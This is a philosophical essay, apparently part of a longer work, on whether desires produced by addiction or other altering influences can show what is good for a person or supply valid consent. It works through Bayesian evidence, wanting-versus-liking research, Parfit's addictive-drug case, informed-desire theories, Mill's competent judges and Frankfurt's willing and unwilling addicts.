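# Whether preferences shaped by addiction or another altering influence can show what is good for a person

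## What a preference is evidence of, and how an influence can change that

People ordinarily treat what a person wants as a guide to what is good for that person. They also treat a competent adult's consent as settling, within limits, what others may do to that adult. Both habits become questionable when an altering influence has changed what the person wants. An altering influence is anything that changes a person's wants other than by giving them reasons or information. Addictive drugs, brain implants and psychiatric treatment can all do this. If the person approves of the change afterward, it is unclear whether their approval shows that the influence was good for them, or makes it permissible.

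Suppose a man injects Anna with heroin, against her will, every day for a month. On the first day she fights him. At the end of the month he offers to stop, and she says she wants more. He takes her answer as proof that he did her no wrong. Hardly anyone would accept this, but the mistake is harder to identify. Anna may be sincere, and she may fully understand what heroin is and what it does. Her wish for more is also hers in the plain sense that she has it, just as her earlier refusal was.

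### Evidence, constituent and permission

Part of the trouble is that a preference can do three different jobs.

A preference can serve as evidence, because wanting something is a fallible sign that it is good for the person who wants it. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people do not always choose with their own interests in view, and that false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Welfare therefore cannot simply be preference satisfaction, but preferences may still indicate it. On Daniel Hausman's view, as Hersch describes it in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, choices are good evidence of well-being when people have true beliefs about their options, judge competently what promotes their well-being, and choose with the aim of promoting it. Hersch's example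 of failure is a smoker who knows she could quit, judges correctly that smoking is bad for her, and smokes anyway from weakness of will. Hersch adds that even where the conditions hold, the same reasoning supports other measures equally well, such as surveys of life satisfaction. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that nobody has yet shown preferences to be reliable enough for the way economists use them.

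Satisfying a preference can also be part of welfare itself. According to the desire theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes satisfaction that constitutes welfare from satisfaction that is only evidence of it. If the desire theory is right, each dose gives Anna something of value just because she wants it. A defender can restrict the theory to informed desires, but that does not obviously exclude Anna's desire, because she knows the facts.

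Finally, a preference can work as permission. Such consent releases other people from duties, as Dougherty writes in *Consent*, and the open questions are how informed, free and competent the person giving it must be. IAI's *The limits of consent* gives the example of tattooing, which is a serious assault if done by force but a service to a willing customer. Even so, reputable shops turn drunk customers away. Valid consent makes the tattoo permissible even if it is hideous and the customer would have been better off without it.

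Calling Anna's wish "authoritative" could mean that it is reliable (she would be likely to want heroin if it were good for her, and unlikely to otherwise), that it is one of the desires whose fulfilment makes her life better, or that it permits another person to inject her. One of these can easily be true without the others. A toddler's delight in a swing is good evidence that the swing is good for him, but he cannot consent to anything. The captor needs permission for the first injection, and a wish that Anna formed a month later could at most permit the next one, unless consent can apply retroactively.

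### How much approval proves

The evidential role lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose an observer thinks it as likely as not that some outcome is good for a person. Without any interference, the person would approve of the outcome with probability 90% if it were good for them and 20% if it were bad. The person approves. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the outcome is good becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

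Suppose an altering influence makes approval 95% likely whether the outcome is good or bad. The same calculation then gives 0.475 / 0.95, or 50%, so the observer has learned nothing from the approval. Approval was informative before because it was 90% likely if the outcome was good and only 20% likely if it was bad, and the influence removes that difference. The result does not depend on whether the person is sincere.

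Most real influences presumably fall somewhere in between. For example, if a person is 95% likely to approve of a good outcome and 70% likely to approve of a bad one, their approval raises the probability that the outcome is good from 50% to about 58%.

| | Approval if good | Approval if bad | Probability of good after approval | Probability of good after disapproval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
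| No influence | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Partial influence | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Complete influence | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is more surprising, because under the partial influence disapproval keeps nearly all of its force as evidence even though approval loses most of its own. A person whom the drug pushes towards approval still disapproves 5% of the time if the outcome is good and 30% of the time if it is bad, a ratio of six to one. So a wish that runs against an influence can be much stronger evidence than a wish that runs with it. This is because the probabilities after each answer, weighted by how often that answer comes, must average out to the starting probability. An answer that comes nearly always can therefore move the probability only a little, while a rare one can move it a long way. In the bottom row, disapproval is just as rare when the outcome is bad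 as when it is good, so neither answer is evidence of whether the outcome is good.

Approval that the influence would have produced anyway is not evidence of benefit or harm, so it leaves the probability of benefit at 50%. The observer has to rely on whatever else they know, and they know enough about a month of forced heroin to put the probability that it benefited the captive far below 50%.

### Wanting and liking

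How much Anna's wish counts as evidence therefore depends on the factual question of whether the wanting a drug produces still tracks how good the drug is for her.

Ordinary wanting does so fairly well. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, describe how a creature with flexible tastes might form desires from experience. It samples a food, registers how good the food proved, and corrects its running average:

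new average = old average + (latest value − old average) / (number of samples so far, including the latest).

If a berry averages 4 over four tastings and scores 9 on the fifth, its average rises to 5. In Holton and Berridge's model, this correction directly changes how strongly the creature desires whatever it is consuming when the correction arrives. The creature need not form any belief about berries. Holton and Berridge identify the correcting signal with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, though they do not insist on the details. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. A berry that is exactly as good as expected produces no correction, but a drug can produce a large one every time, whatever its value to the person who takes it. In the table, the drug raises the chance of wanting in both columns.

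Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction in 1993. According to the theory, repeated doses of a drug make the dopamine system of vulnerable people lastingly over-reactive to the drug and to cues for it, such as a syringe or a familiar street. Wanting, the pull towards a thing, then grows without a matching growth in liking, the pleasure it gives.

The experiments that separated wanting from liking began with rats, whose facial reactions show liking. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that rats missing 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions lost their wanting and never ate or drank of their own accord. They still liked sweetness, and licked their lips as usual when an experimenter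 put sugar solution in their mouths.

Holton and Berridge describe experiments in which Cindy Wyvell trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, on separate days, to associate a sound with free sugar. She then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the brains of some of them. These rats showed no more pleasure in sugar than the others, and without the sound they pressed the lever no more often. When the sound played, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than undrugged rats that heard the same sound. The extra pressing started and stopped with the sound. It is unlikely that the rats' opinion of sugar changed that quickly.

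An animal may be able to want something that it does not like at all. Robinson and Berridge report that rats will keep returning to a rod that shocks them, and climb a barrier to reach it, if experimenters pair the rod with stimulation of the amygdala, a region that feeds into the same circuits. *Wanting what hurts*, a follow-up from November 2025, presents this as a possible laboratory prototype of addictive motivation, but notes that no addicted human has received such stimulation.

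The human evidence is less dramatic but closer to Anna's case. In one study that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for a very low dose of cocaine and one for salt water. They said that both were placebo and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Some patients with Parkinson's disease crave and overuse the medication that raises their dopamine without liking it any better than other patients do. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. As this last result suggests, an addicted person may enjoy the drug as much as ever. The theory requires only that wanting has grown out of proportion to enjoyment.

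The drug need not distort everything Anna thinks. Holton and Berridge observe that cravings like hers persist even in people who believe the drug is nasty and worthless. If Anna says "I want more, and it is ruining me", she has given two pieces of testimony. The drug pushes her towards the first, so it is weak evidence of what is good for her. She says the second despite the drug's influence, and the arithmetic gives us reason to take it seriously.

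### The view that addictive desires are ordinary appetites

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reject much of this picture. In *Addiction is not an affliction* (2007), they argued that addiction is a strong preference like other appetites, and that the problem it poses is managing pleasure. *A Liberal Account of Addiction* (2010) challenges the idea that addiction compromises self-control. In *Pleasure and Addiction* (2013), Kennett, Matthews and Snoek quote the three claims on which the view rests: we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire, we do not know whether an addict acts autonomously in using, and addictive desires are "just strong, regular appetitive desires". In support, Foddy and Savulescu note that most people give up drugs by about 35, often for ordinary reasons such as a pregnancy.

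They also reply to the point about testimony. Addicted people face heavy social pressure to say that they hate the drug and cannot help themselves, since admitting that they enjoy it is the worst thing they could say. If so, social pressure shapes their disavowal, and an observer should discount it by the same rule as their approval.

Kennett and her colleagues reply that the 69 subjects they interviewed talked freely about pleasure, which is not what one would expect of people hiding it. Many valued the pleasure of the drug but not the life that came with it, and described pleasure fading and resentment growing over the years. Kennett and her colleagues also argue that the claim that addicts seek reward is trivially true if "reward" means whatever moves a person to act, and looks false of the most severely addicted if it means pleasure.

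The disagreement affects how far Anna's desire for heroin can show what is good for her. If the desire is an ordinary appetite, it is decent evidence that heroin gives her pleasure, though pleasure is only part of what is good for her. If sensitisation has produced the desire, its strength is poor evidence even that heroin gives her pleasure.

Scientists have not settled the matter either. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, argues that people take drugs because they expect a great deal from them, especially when miserable. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* reports that Hogarth also objects that the effects of drug cues do not correlate with the severity of addiction. Heroin is one of the contested drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid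 drugs?*, acknowledge brain scans in which heroin gave users a euphoric high with no detectable rise in dopamine. They reply that those users were on methadone and within a day of their last dose, when tolerance can hide sensitisation. They also cite another study, in which morphine produced a change in the scan that may correspond to a nearly fivefold rise in dopamine. They concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

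Recent work tends to keep the theory and add to it. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, a review from July 2026, combines cue-triggered wanting with habit and relief from distress. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, from August 2026, calls the theory "useful, but incomplete". The philosopher Hanna Pickard goes further in her 2026 book *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, where, according to Publishers Weekly's review, she argues that no single explanation fits all addiction. Robinson and Berridge restrict their theory to a vulnerable minority who become compulsive users, and estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. It seems well established that wanting can separate from liking, but we can't infer that this has happened to a given person because she uses heroin, or even because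 she asks for it.

### Why having a cause does not discredit a desire

Every desire has causes, so we can't dismiss Anna's wish just because the injections caused it. A teacher who plays Bach to a bored class for a year may leave some of them wanting to hear more, and friends pick up each other's tastes in food and jokes while hardly giving each other reasons. According to Kennett and colleagues, Foddy and Savulescu make a similar point about the brain. They say that sugar, sex and gambling change it too, and that drugs differ mainly in acting on it more directly.

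An influence can cause a preference and also make it better evidence of what is good for a person. Suppose that a year of good teaching makes pupils 95% likely to approve of a piece of music if it is worth their time and only 10% likely if it is not. If the music had an even chance of being worth their time, their approval raises that chance to about 90%, compared with 82% in the untouched case. Their approval is more informative because the teaching widened the gap between the two likelihoods, whereas the drug closes it. The question to ask about an influence is therefore whether it widens or narrows that gap. This tests only how reliable a preference is as evidence, not whether the desire is properly the person's own, given where it came from and whether they endorse it.

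### Soft and hard paternalism

Someone who thinks Anna is wrong about her own good still has to decide whether to override her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, solely because the interferer believes it will benefit them. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he does not speak their language. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) states the soft doctrine more generally, as the view that interference is justifiable only when the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary.

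If the captor claims that he acted for Anna's good, he cannot appeal to soft paternalism, since nothing impaired her refusal on the first day. A friend who now locks the door to keep her from heroin is a harder case. A hard paternalist can defend the friend by arguing that heroin is bad for her. A soft paternalist must show that her choice is impaired, and the scientific evidence for that is qualified. Holton and Berridge conclude that addictive desires are very difficult but not impossible to resist. Smokers on an aeroplane, for example, wait until it lands. Robinson and Berridge describe a "motivational compulsion" that a person may resist many times but that eventually prevails by distorting choice itself. How much distortion makes a choice involuntary is partly a moral question, and doctors face it when they ask people addicted to heroin to consent to receiving it. Showing that Anna's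 preference is poor evidence of her own good does not establish that her choice is involuntary, because people can choose voluntarily, and be entitled to have others respect the choice, while being mistaken about what is good for them.

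## Parfit's addictive drug and the desire theory of welfare

According to the desire theory of welfare, what is good for Anna is getting what she wants. Anyone who tells her that she wants what is bad for her assumes that this theory is false. If the theory is true, a desire caused by an injected drug seems to count as much as any other. Parfit (1984) devised a case that makes this implication hard to accept in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*.

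### A drug with no pleasure in it

Parfit imagines telling a man, here called Ben, that he is about to make Ben's life go better by injecting him with an addictive drug. Ben will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it will become very painful if he does not fulfil it within an hour. That will never happen, because Parfit gives him ample supplies. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and Ben will otherwise spend the rest of his days as he does now. He would rather not become an addict and will always mildly regret it, because he dislikes the thought of being addicted to anything and carrying the drug around is a nuisance.

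Anna's heroin could harm her in many ways at once. Parfit's drug has hardly any of the usual harms, so his example involves little more than a strong desire that is promptly fulfilled.

Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's desires about their own life or state of mind. (He has already set aside desires about other things. Otherwise, if Ben once hoped that a sick stranger would recover, the stranger's recovery would improve Ben's life even if he never heard of it.) A fulfilled desire gets a positive number and an unfulfilled one a negative number, and stronger desires get larger numbers. Suppose Ben's craving has strength 8, his daily regret 2 and the daily nuisance 1, and that the injection also frustrates, once and for all, an earlier wish worth 50 not to become an addict. After a year the drug has changed his total by

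365 × (8 − 2 − 1) − 50 = 1,775.

So the summative theory implies that Parfit has benefited Ben, and that the benefit grows every year. The daily gain of 5 would disappear only if Ben's regret rose from 2 to 7. The theory also implies that a drug that produced the craving three times a day would be even better for him, since it would add 21 a day.

Parfit finds this implausible, and one need not think that only pleasure matters to agree with him. He also rejects the obvious revision, which is to leave out any desire that Ben would prefer not to have, because of what it implies about pain. A man in agony intensely wants not to be in that state. He would prefer not to have this desire, because the state would not hurt if he did not mind it. The revised theory would leave out his desire, and so imply that agony cannot be bad for him.

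### Counting only global preferences

Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The theory then gives the answer Parfit wanted, because Ben prefers not to become an addict and, once addicted, prefers to be cured. His morning cravings do not count separately, because he already took them into account when he formed his view of the addicted life.

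In his second argument for it, Parfit imagines a choice between fifty years of extremely high quality and an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If one adds up fulfilled desires, the endless life must eventually count as better. Parfit does not believe it would be better, and he expects that he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he had.

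Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, answers this second argument with a series of small steps. A life of 100 years in which each year is 95% as good as before seems clearly better than the original 50-year life. Doubling the length again and making each year another 5% less good seems better still. Each step multiplies the life's total value by 1.9, and after 45 steps a year is worth about a tenth of a year in the original life. If "better than" is transitive, the very long, drab life is better than the short, splendid one. Someone who globally prefers every life in the series to the one before it, and also prefers the first to the last, has inconsistent preferences, and a theory built on those preferences would be inconsistent too.

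Heathwood also doubts that "global" has a clear meaning. If Ben hoped to become a philosopher, that hope would be a large matter to him, but it would not be about his whole life. This morning's injection is a small matter, but he can still consider it as a whole. If considering it as a whole is enough to make the craving global, Parfit's solution fails.

Counting only a person's overall preference also raises a problem. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, imagines a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five others. On the whole he prefers the outcome in which he dies, so this view implies that he has done what is best for himself, when surely he has sacrificed himself. A summative theory avoids this result, since by dying he loses all the desires he would have gone on to fulfil. The trolley case therefore gives the desire theorist a reason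 to add up desires, although Ben's case gives a reason not to.

### A drug that changes the global preference as well

Parfit applies his argument to people who would globally prefer the same alternative whichever way their lives went. Ben is such a person, because the drug gives him a craving but does not change his opinion of his life. A stronger drug might change that opinion too, so that within a month Ben would be glad of the whole arrangement.

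Parfit discusses a case with the same structure that doesn't involve drugs. He could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He stays, and never regrets it. If that showed that staying gave him the better evening, the same reasoning would show that the party was better if he had gone and never regretted that. Each evening would then be better than the other, which is impossible. So a person's approval of the life they actually got cannot, by itself, establish that it was the better one.

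Parfit suggests comparing how strong a person's preferences would be in each alternative. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of *King Lear*, then *King Lear* gives him the better evening. This works well for evenings but gives the wrong answer about the stronger drug. Suppose that without the drug Ben would prefer his ordinary life with strength 6, and that with it he would prefer the addicted life with strength 9. He gets the life he globally prefers either way, but his preference is stronger as an addict. Parfit's rule therefore favours the injection, by a wider margin the more enthusiasm the drug produces.

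Heathwood accepts a conclusion of this kind. In a case he calls the Brand-New Life, an eccentric billionaire offers a person a new life in a city that does not appeal to them, among people they have no wish to know, with a career that bores them. A pill will gradually make them want all of it and stop missing the old life. The new life will fulfil far more of the desires they come to have. Heathwood thinks it would be better for him to accept, but he would refuse, and he does not think refusing would be irrational. What a person has reason to choose may depend on more than what would benefit them most.

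The alternative is to judge both lives by the desires the person actually has. Heathwood objects that the verdict would then depend on the choice, because the new life would be worse for the person if they refused it and better if they accepted it. Judging by Ben's desires before the injection would keep the verdict fixed, but then nobody could benefit from trying a cuisine they do not yet want but would come to love. The global theory does not solve the separate problem of how to weigh an earlier self against a later one.

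### Desires that attract and desires that only move

The trouble may lie in the sort of desire the drug produces. Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the other sense, which involves genuine attraction, they find the thing appealing and view it with some enthusiasm. In an example he borrows from Justin Gosling, a man longs for a walk in the country but goes to sit with a depressed friend. The man wanted to visit his friend in the behavioural sense, since he freely chose to, but the visit did not appeal to him. On Heathwood's theory, a person's life goes better only when they get what they want in the second sense.

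The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in an odd state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees, though nothing about doing so appeals to him. It is hard to believe that he benefits each time he turns one on, and Heathwood suspects that Parfit's addict is in a similar condition. If so, the morning injections add 0 to Ben's total instead of 8, and his regret makes the drug slightly bad for him.

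Heathwood holds that the injection benefits Ben if it really does attract him. Similarly, a friend who introduces Ben to coffee gives him a daily desire that he can easily fulfil. Heathwood adds that the word "addict" may distort our judgment, because psychologists reserve it for conditions that cause significant distress or harm, and Parfit has removed both from the story. Heathwood also suspects that the story is impossible. According to Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If Ben wants the injection, notices that it is happening and continues to want it, he is enjoying it, even if the story is written to exclude enjoyment.

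This is persuasive about coffee, but in real addiction wanting can grow without liking. The cocaine users who favoured the cocaine button without realising it seem to have wanted the drug only in the behavioural sense, so Heathwood's theory can disregard that want. A vivid craving is different because it does attract the person. Suppose Ben's craving attracts him intensely until the needle goes in and then vanishes, so that he never wants the injection while he is having it. Heathwood's argument about pleasure does not apply here, but his theory counts desires for later things as well as present ones, so it implies that each disappointing injection would still benefit Ben.

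A defender of the desire theory could require the attraction to last until the person gets what they want. But on Heathwood's view, being attracted to something while believing that one has it is taking pleasure in it. The revised theory would then be hard to distinguish from one on which only pleasure counts, except when the belief is false.

Heathwood answers the objection that his theory leaves out too much. A being might pursue goals with no feeling at all, winning at chess as IBM's computer Deep Blue did, and winning might seem good for it. He replies that nothing can benefit such a being, because it does not mind losing and gets nothing out of winning. That seems an acceptable result. The stronger drug is a more serious problem for his theory, because it makes the addicted life attractive in exactly the sense that Heathwood requires.

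### Creating a desire in order to fulfil it

Another possible explanation is that Parfit only met a need he had created. In an example from Christoph Fehige, someone paints a tree in Sydney red and gives a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Kate has one more fulfilled desire than before, but it is hard to see how anyone has done her a favour. Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that a desire theorist can value satisfying the desires people already have while being neutral about creating new satisfied ones.

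*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay on the ethics of changing people's attitudes, develops this idea with a pill adapted from Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would make him abandon them all and spend his life happily reading science. He would, by stipulation, be better off on every subjective measure, including the fulfilment of his global preferences. The essay argues that the pill would still be worse for him if he prefers not to take it. Declining it differs from ignoring a smoker's future pains, which neglects attitudes the smoker will have, because the attitudes the pill would have produced never exist if he declines it.

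Ben's case shows why this view is hard to state. Once he has the craving, he is surely better off with his dose than without it. But if every dose benefits him and the first injection leads to thousands of doses, it is puzzling that the first injection does not benefit him too.

Fehige answers that desires are like debts: an unfulfilled desire is bad for a person, and fulfilling it only brings them back to zero. On this view, the craving adds nothing to Ben's total as long as he meets it. His regret and the nuisance still come to −3 a day, so the drug harms him. But the view also implies a very bleak picture of life. A person who got everything they ever wanted would be no better off than if they had never existed, and a person with a single unmet desire would be worse off than if they had never existed.

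Another answer is that whether a desire counts depends on who is deciding. When Parfit is choosing whether to inject Ben, the craving does not count, because he decides whether Ben ever has it. It does count for the nurse who arrives later, because Ben will have it whatever she does. This gives plausible advice to each of them, but it makes Ben's level of welfare vary with who is asking and when. It also has an unwelcome consequence for Anna. At the end of the month, her craving no longer depends on what the captor does next, so on this view he could count it and correctly conclude that he had benefited her by creating it.

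Neutrality about new desires also faces objections. It seems good to introduce a friend to a hobby he comes to love. Death seems bad for a newborn largely because the child loses a life it does not yet want. And if Parfit gave Ben the craving but no supply of the drug, he would plainly harm Ben. A defender of neutrality must therefore explain why creating a frustrated desire matters when creating a fulfilled one does not.

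*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a compromise in which new satisfactions can outweigh old attachments only if the gain passes some threshold. It rejects this compromise because it still imposes on people attitudes that are not theirs. Ben's case suggests another reason to reject it. His gain comes to 72,950 over forty years, and satisfying a strong enough craving would produce a gain that passes any threshold.

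### What Ben would want if he knew everything

Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if they were better informed. This works well for ordinary mistakes. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe Ahmed, who prefers to leave home at 6 because he wrongly believes he would otherwise miss the 7 o'clock train. If he could leave at 6.30 and still catch the train, leaving at 6 is not better for him just because he prefers it.

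Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire passes the test if it would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton's 1986 version appeals to what a fully informed and rational counterpart of a person would want that person to want, which can differ from what the counterpart wants for himself. Someone who knows how a detective novel ends has no wish to read it, for example, but might well want his uninformed self to read it. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) retells Railton's own example, in which a man called Lonnie feels unwell and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help him, and would want his uninformed self to want those instead.

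Ben has made no mistake of this kind, since he knows what is in the syringe and what it will do. His craving does not rest on a belief, so correcting his beliefs may not change it, just as heroin cravings persist in people who think the drug worthless. The craving might therefore pass Brandt's test. Railton's version does better with the original drug, since a fully informed Ben who still regretted his addiction would presumably want to be rid of the craving. With the stronger drug, the result depends on whether the informed Ben is Ben as he was before or after the injection.

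Greaves and Lederman note that theorists disagree about whether idealised preferences must agree with a person's actual basic values. Requiring agreement does not help here, because the drug has altered those values before the idealising begins. Stipulating that no rational person wants a pointless injection would help, but Greaves and Lederman rule out such conditions for a true preference theory, because the theory would then rely on some other account of what is good.

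To compare whole lives, a fully informed judge must know what each is like for the person living it. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that acquiring this knowledge may change the judge so much that the verdict no longer shows what is good for the original person. Sobel called the whole approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*.

If the judge learned about the lives by living through them one after another, what she learned in one would affect how she experienced the next, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. A person who has been a celebrated surgeon cannot then find out what it is like to have known only one village. Sobel instead considers a judge who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. She would still have to weigh the lives from some standpoint, and her judgment might depend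 on when she made it.

According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper, the accounts Rosati attacks require a person to comprehend her possible lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. Rosati questions the authority of these accounts because a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and someone transformed by all that imagined experience might care about quite different things.

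This objection is especially clear in the case of heroin. Suppose that someone wants to know whether a life with heroin would be good for her, and that full information includes knowing what the craving feels like. If her informed counterpart acquires the craving, the drug has shaped the preference being used to evaluate it, and the counterpart would probably approve of the life whether it was good or bad. If the counterpart never acquires the craving, she lacks some of the information. Remembering the craving without still having it might be enough, but people who have given up smoking know how poorly a memory conveys what it was like to want a cigarette.

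Norlin replies that the argument affects only accounts that require full information. A theory could require less, such as reliable reports about how heroin users' lives turn out. This is a good reply for many practical choices, but the theorist must still explain how much information is enough. The reply may also suffice for Parfit's original drug, since a person would learn little from experiencing an injection that feels like nothing.

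Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to Rosati's objection that the informed judge starts from a person's current motivations, even though the person may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu proposes counting those ideals among the motivations. An addicted person's ideal of a sober life would then have some weight against the craving, but this solution fails if the drug has replaced the person's ideals too.

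Zhuang also worries that what a fully informed version of a person wants for them may not benefit the actual person. David feels nothing for music, but a fully informed David would love it and would want him to go to a nearby festival. Zhuang argues that it is strange to call the festival good for David as he is if he would not enjoy it. The same problem arises if a person's informed counterpart has acquired a taste for heroin. Her recommendation may reflect what suits her rather than the person who has to live with it.

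### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). On his test, one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation. Because Mill relies on many actual people rather than Railton's single imaginary judge, nobody has to live every possible life. His test also treats people's preferences as something like testimony about the pleasures, and some of those people may be unreliable witnesses.

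Mill saw the difficulty that addiction raises. Many people who know the higher pleasures, such as those of the intellect, give them up for lower ones. He replied that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they devoted themselves to the lower, so they were no longer choosing between the two. For Mill, a competent judge must have tried both and still be able to enjoy both.

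That condition would exclude a heavy user who can now take pleasure only in heroin. It might admit many other users, but both those who never became addicted and former addicts lack something that Mill's test requires. On Robinson and Berridge's estimate, most people who try heroin do not become addicted. These people can compare its pleasure with ordinary ones, but they do not know what an addicted life is like. Former addicts do know, but their sensitisation may outlast their use, and they have reasons of their own to speak badly of what they gave up.

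Mill's test would also be circular if preferring the drug were itself taken as proof that a judge is damaged. He needs separate evidence that she has lost a capacity, for example that food, company and music no longer please her even when no drug is in prospect. The test is of little use in Ben's case, because his drug offers no pleasure to compare with any other.

### The objective list

In all the theories so far, desires or pleasures determine what is good for Ben, so a drug that changes enough of what he wants or enjoys can change what is good for him. An objective-list theory avoids this because it holds that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include deception, manipulation and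 the loss of liberty or dignity. An injection that does nothing gives Ben none of the good things, however much he wants it and however glad the stronger drug makes him. Anna's captor has inflicted several of the bad things on her.

The theory allows a desire to be mistaken even when the person has every relevant fact. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit supposes that this man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to go on counting. A theory based on informed desire implies that counting may be best for him. Later writers often credit Henry Sidgwick with the informed-desire account, which Parfit points out Sidgwick gave up because of such cases. Sidgwick held that what is good for a person is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

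The list does not resolve every case of an altering influence, however. Arneson's original pill made the person who took it want things like casual sex and television, and a list theorist can easily condemn that. The version in which the man leaves Sam to read science is harder to condemn, because knowledge is on the list. The theorist would have to show that the marriage and friendships the man loses are worth more than the learning he gains, and the list by itself does not include the relative values of these goods.

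The main problem with a pure list theory is that it could count a life as good even if it meant nothing to the person living it. Railton objected that it would be "intolerably alienated" to suppose that someone's good might fail to engage them at all. Suppose that Anna escapes, gives up heroin, and returns to her work, her children and her books, but for years feels no interest in any of them. A pure list theory implies that her life is going well. Parfit was drawn to a compromise on which it is good for someone to have knowledge or beauty in their life and to want it strongly, but neither the having nor the wanting has value alone. On that view, Ben gains nothing from his injections because he wants something worthless, and Anna gains nothing from her books until she starts to care about them again.

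## The willing addict: endorsement and origin as tests of a desire

On Parfit's compromise, Anna's books are good for her only once she cares about them. Suppose her captor secretly gave her a second drug that made her care. She would feel the interest, but many people would hesitate to call it hers. Consent raises the same doubt, because a wish that someone else has produced in a person seems a poor basis for permission. Philosophers have therefore tried to separate a person's own desires from those that have merely happened to her. Some look at whether she endorses the desire, and others at how she came to have it.

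### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguishes first-order desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires about one's own desires. He imagines a therapist who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand them better, but who does not want to take the drug. Often, though, a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he calls the desire that actually moves a person her will.

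He then describes three men with the same physiological addiction, each of whom always gives in to it. The unwilling addict hates his condition. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he takes the drug, he can intelligibly say that a force other than his own is moving him, since he has sided with the desire that lost. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but does not care which wins. He may be clever about getting the drug, yet he never considers whether he wants this craving to move him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

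Frankfurt thinks that even the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he approved of it. But since he does approve, he has made the craving his own, so he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the two cases are unusual in separating control from self-expression. Both addicts lack control over what they do, but only the willing addict expresses himself in doing it.

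Before an operation ten years ago, Clara told her surgeon that she dreaded becoming dependent on painkillers. He prescribed an opioid, the pain went away, and a craving grew too gradually for her to notice. She now contentedly takes a steady dose every evening. Her supply is legal and cheap, and she has kept her job and her friends. She is glad to be someone who wants the drug, so on Frankfurt's test her desire is her own.

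That does not make it good evidence that the drug benefits her. Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. His test bears more directly on the constituent role of preferences, because a desire theorist could count only the desires that a person endorses. Parfit rejected a theory of this kind because a man in agony would prefer not to mind the pain, so the theory would not count his wish for relief. Frankfurt's notion of a volition avoids that objection, because the man does mind the pain and wants his wish for relief to move him. But it also readmits Ben's craving. Ben would rather not be addicted, but each morning he will be in pain in an hour if he does nothing, so he presumably wants to act on the craving.

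### Watson's objection

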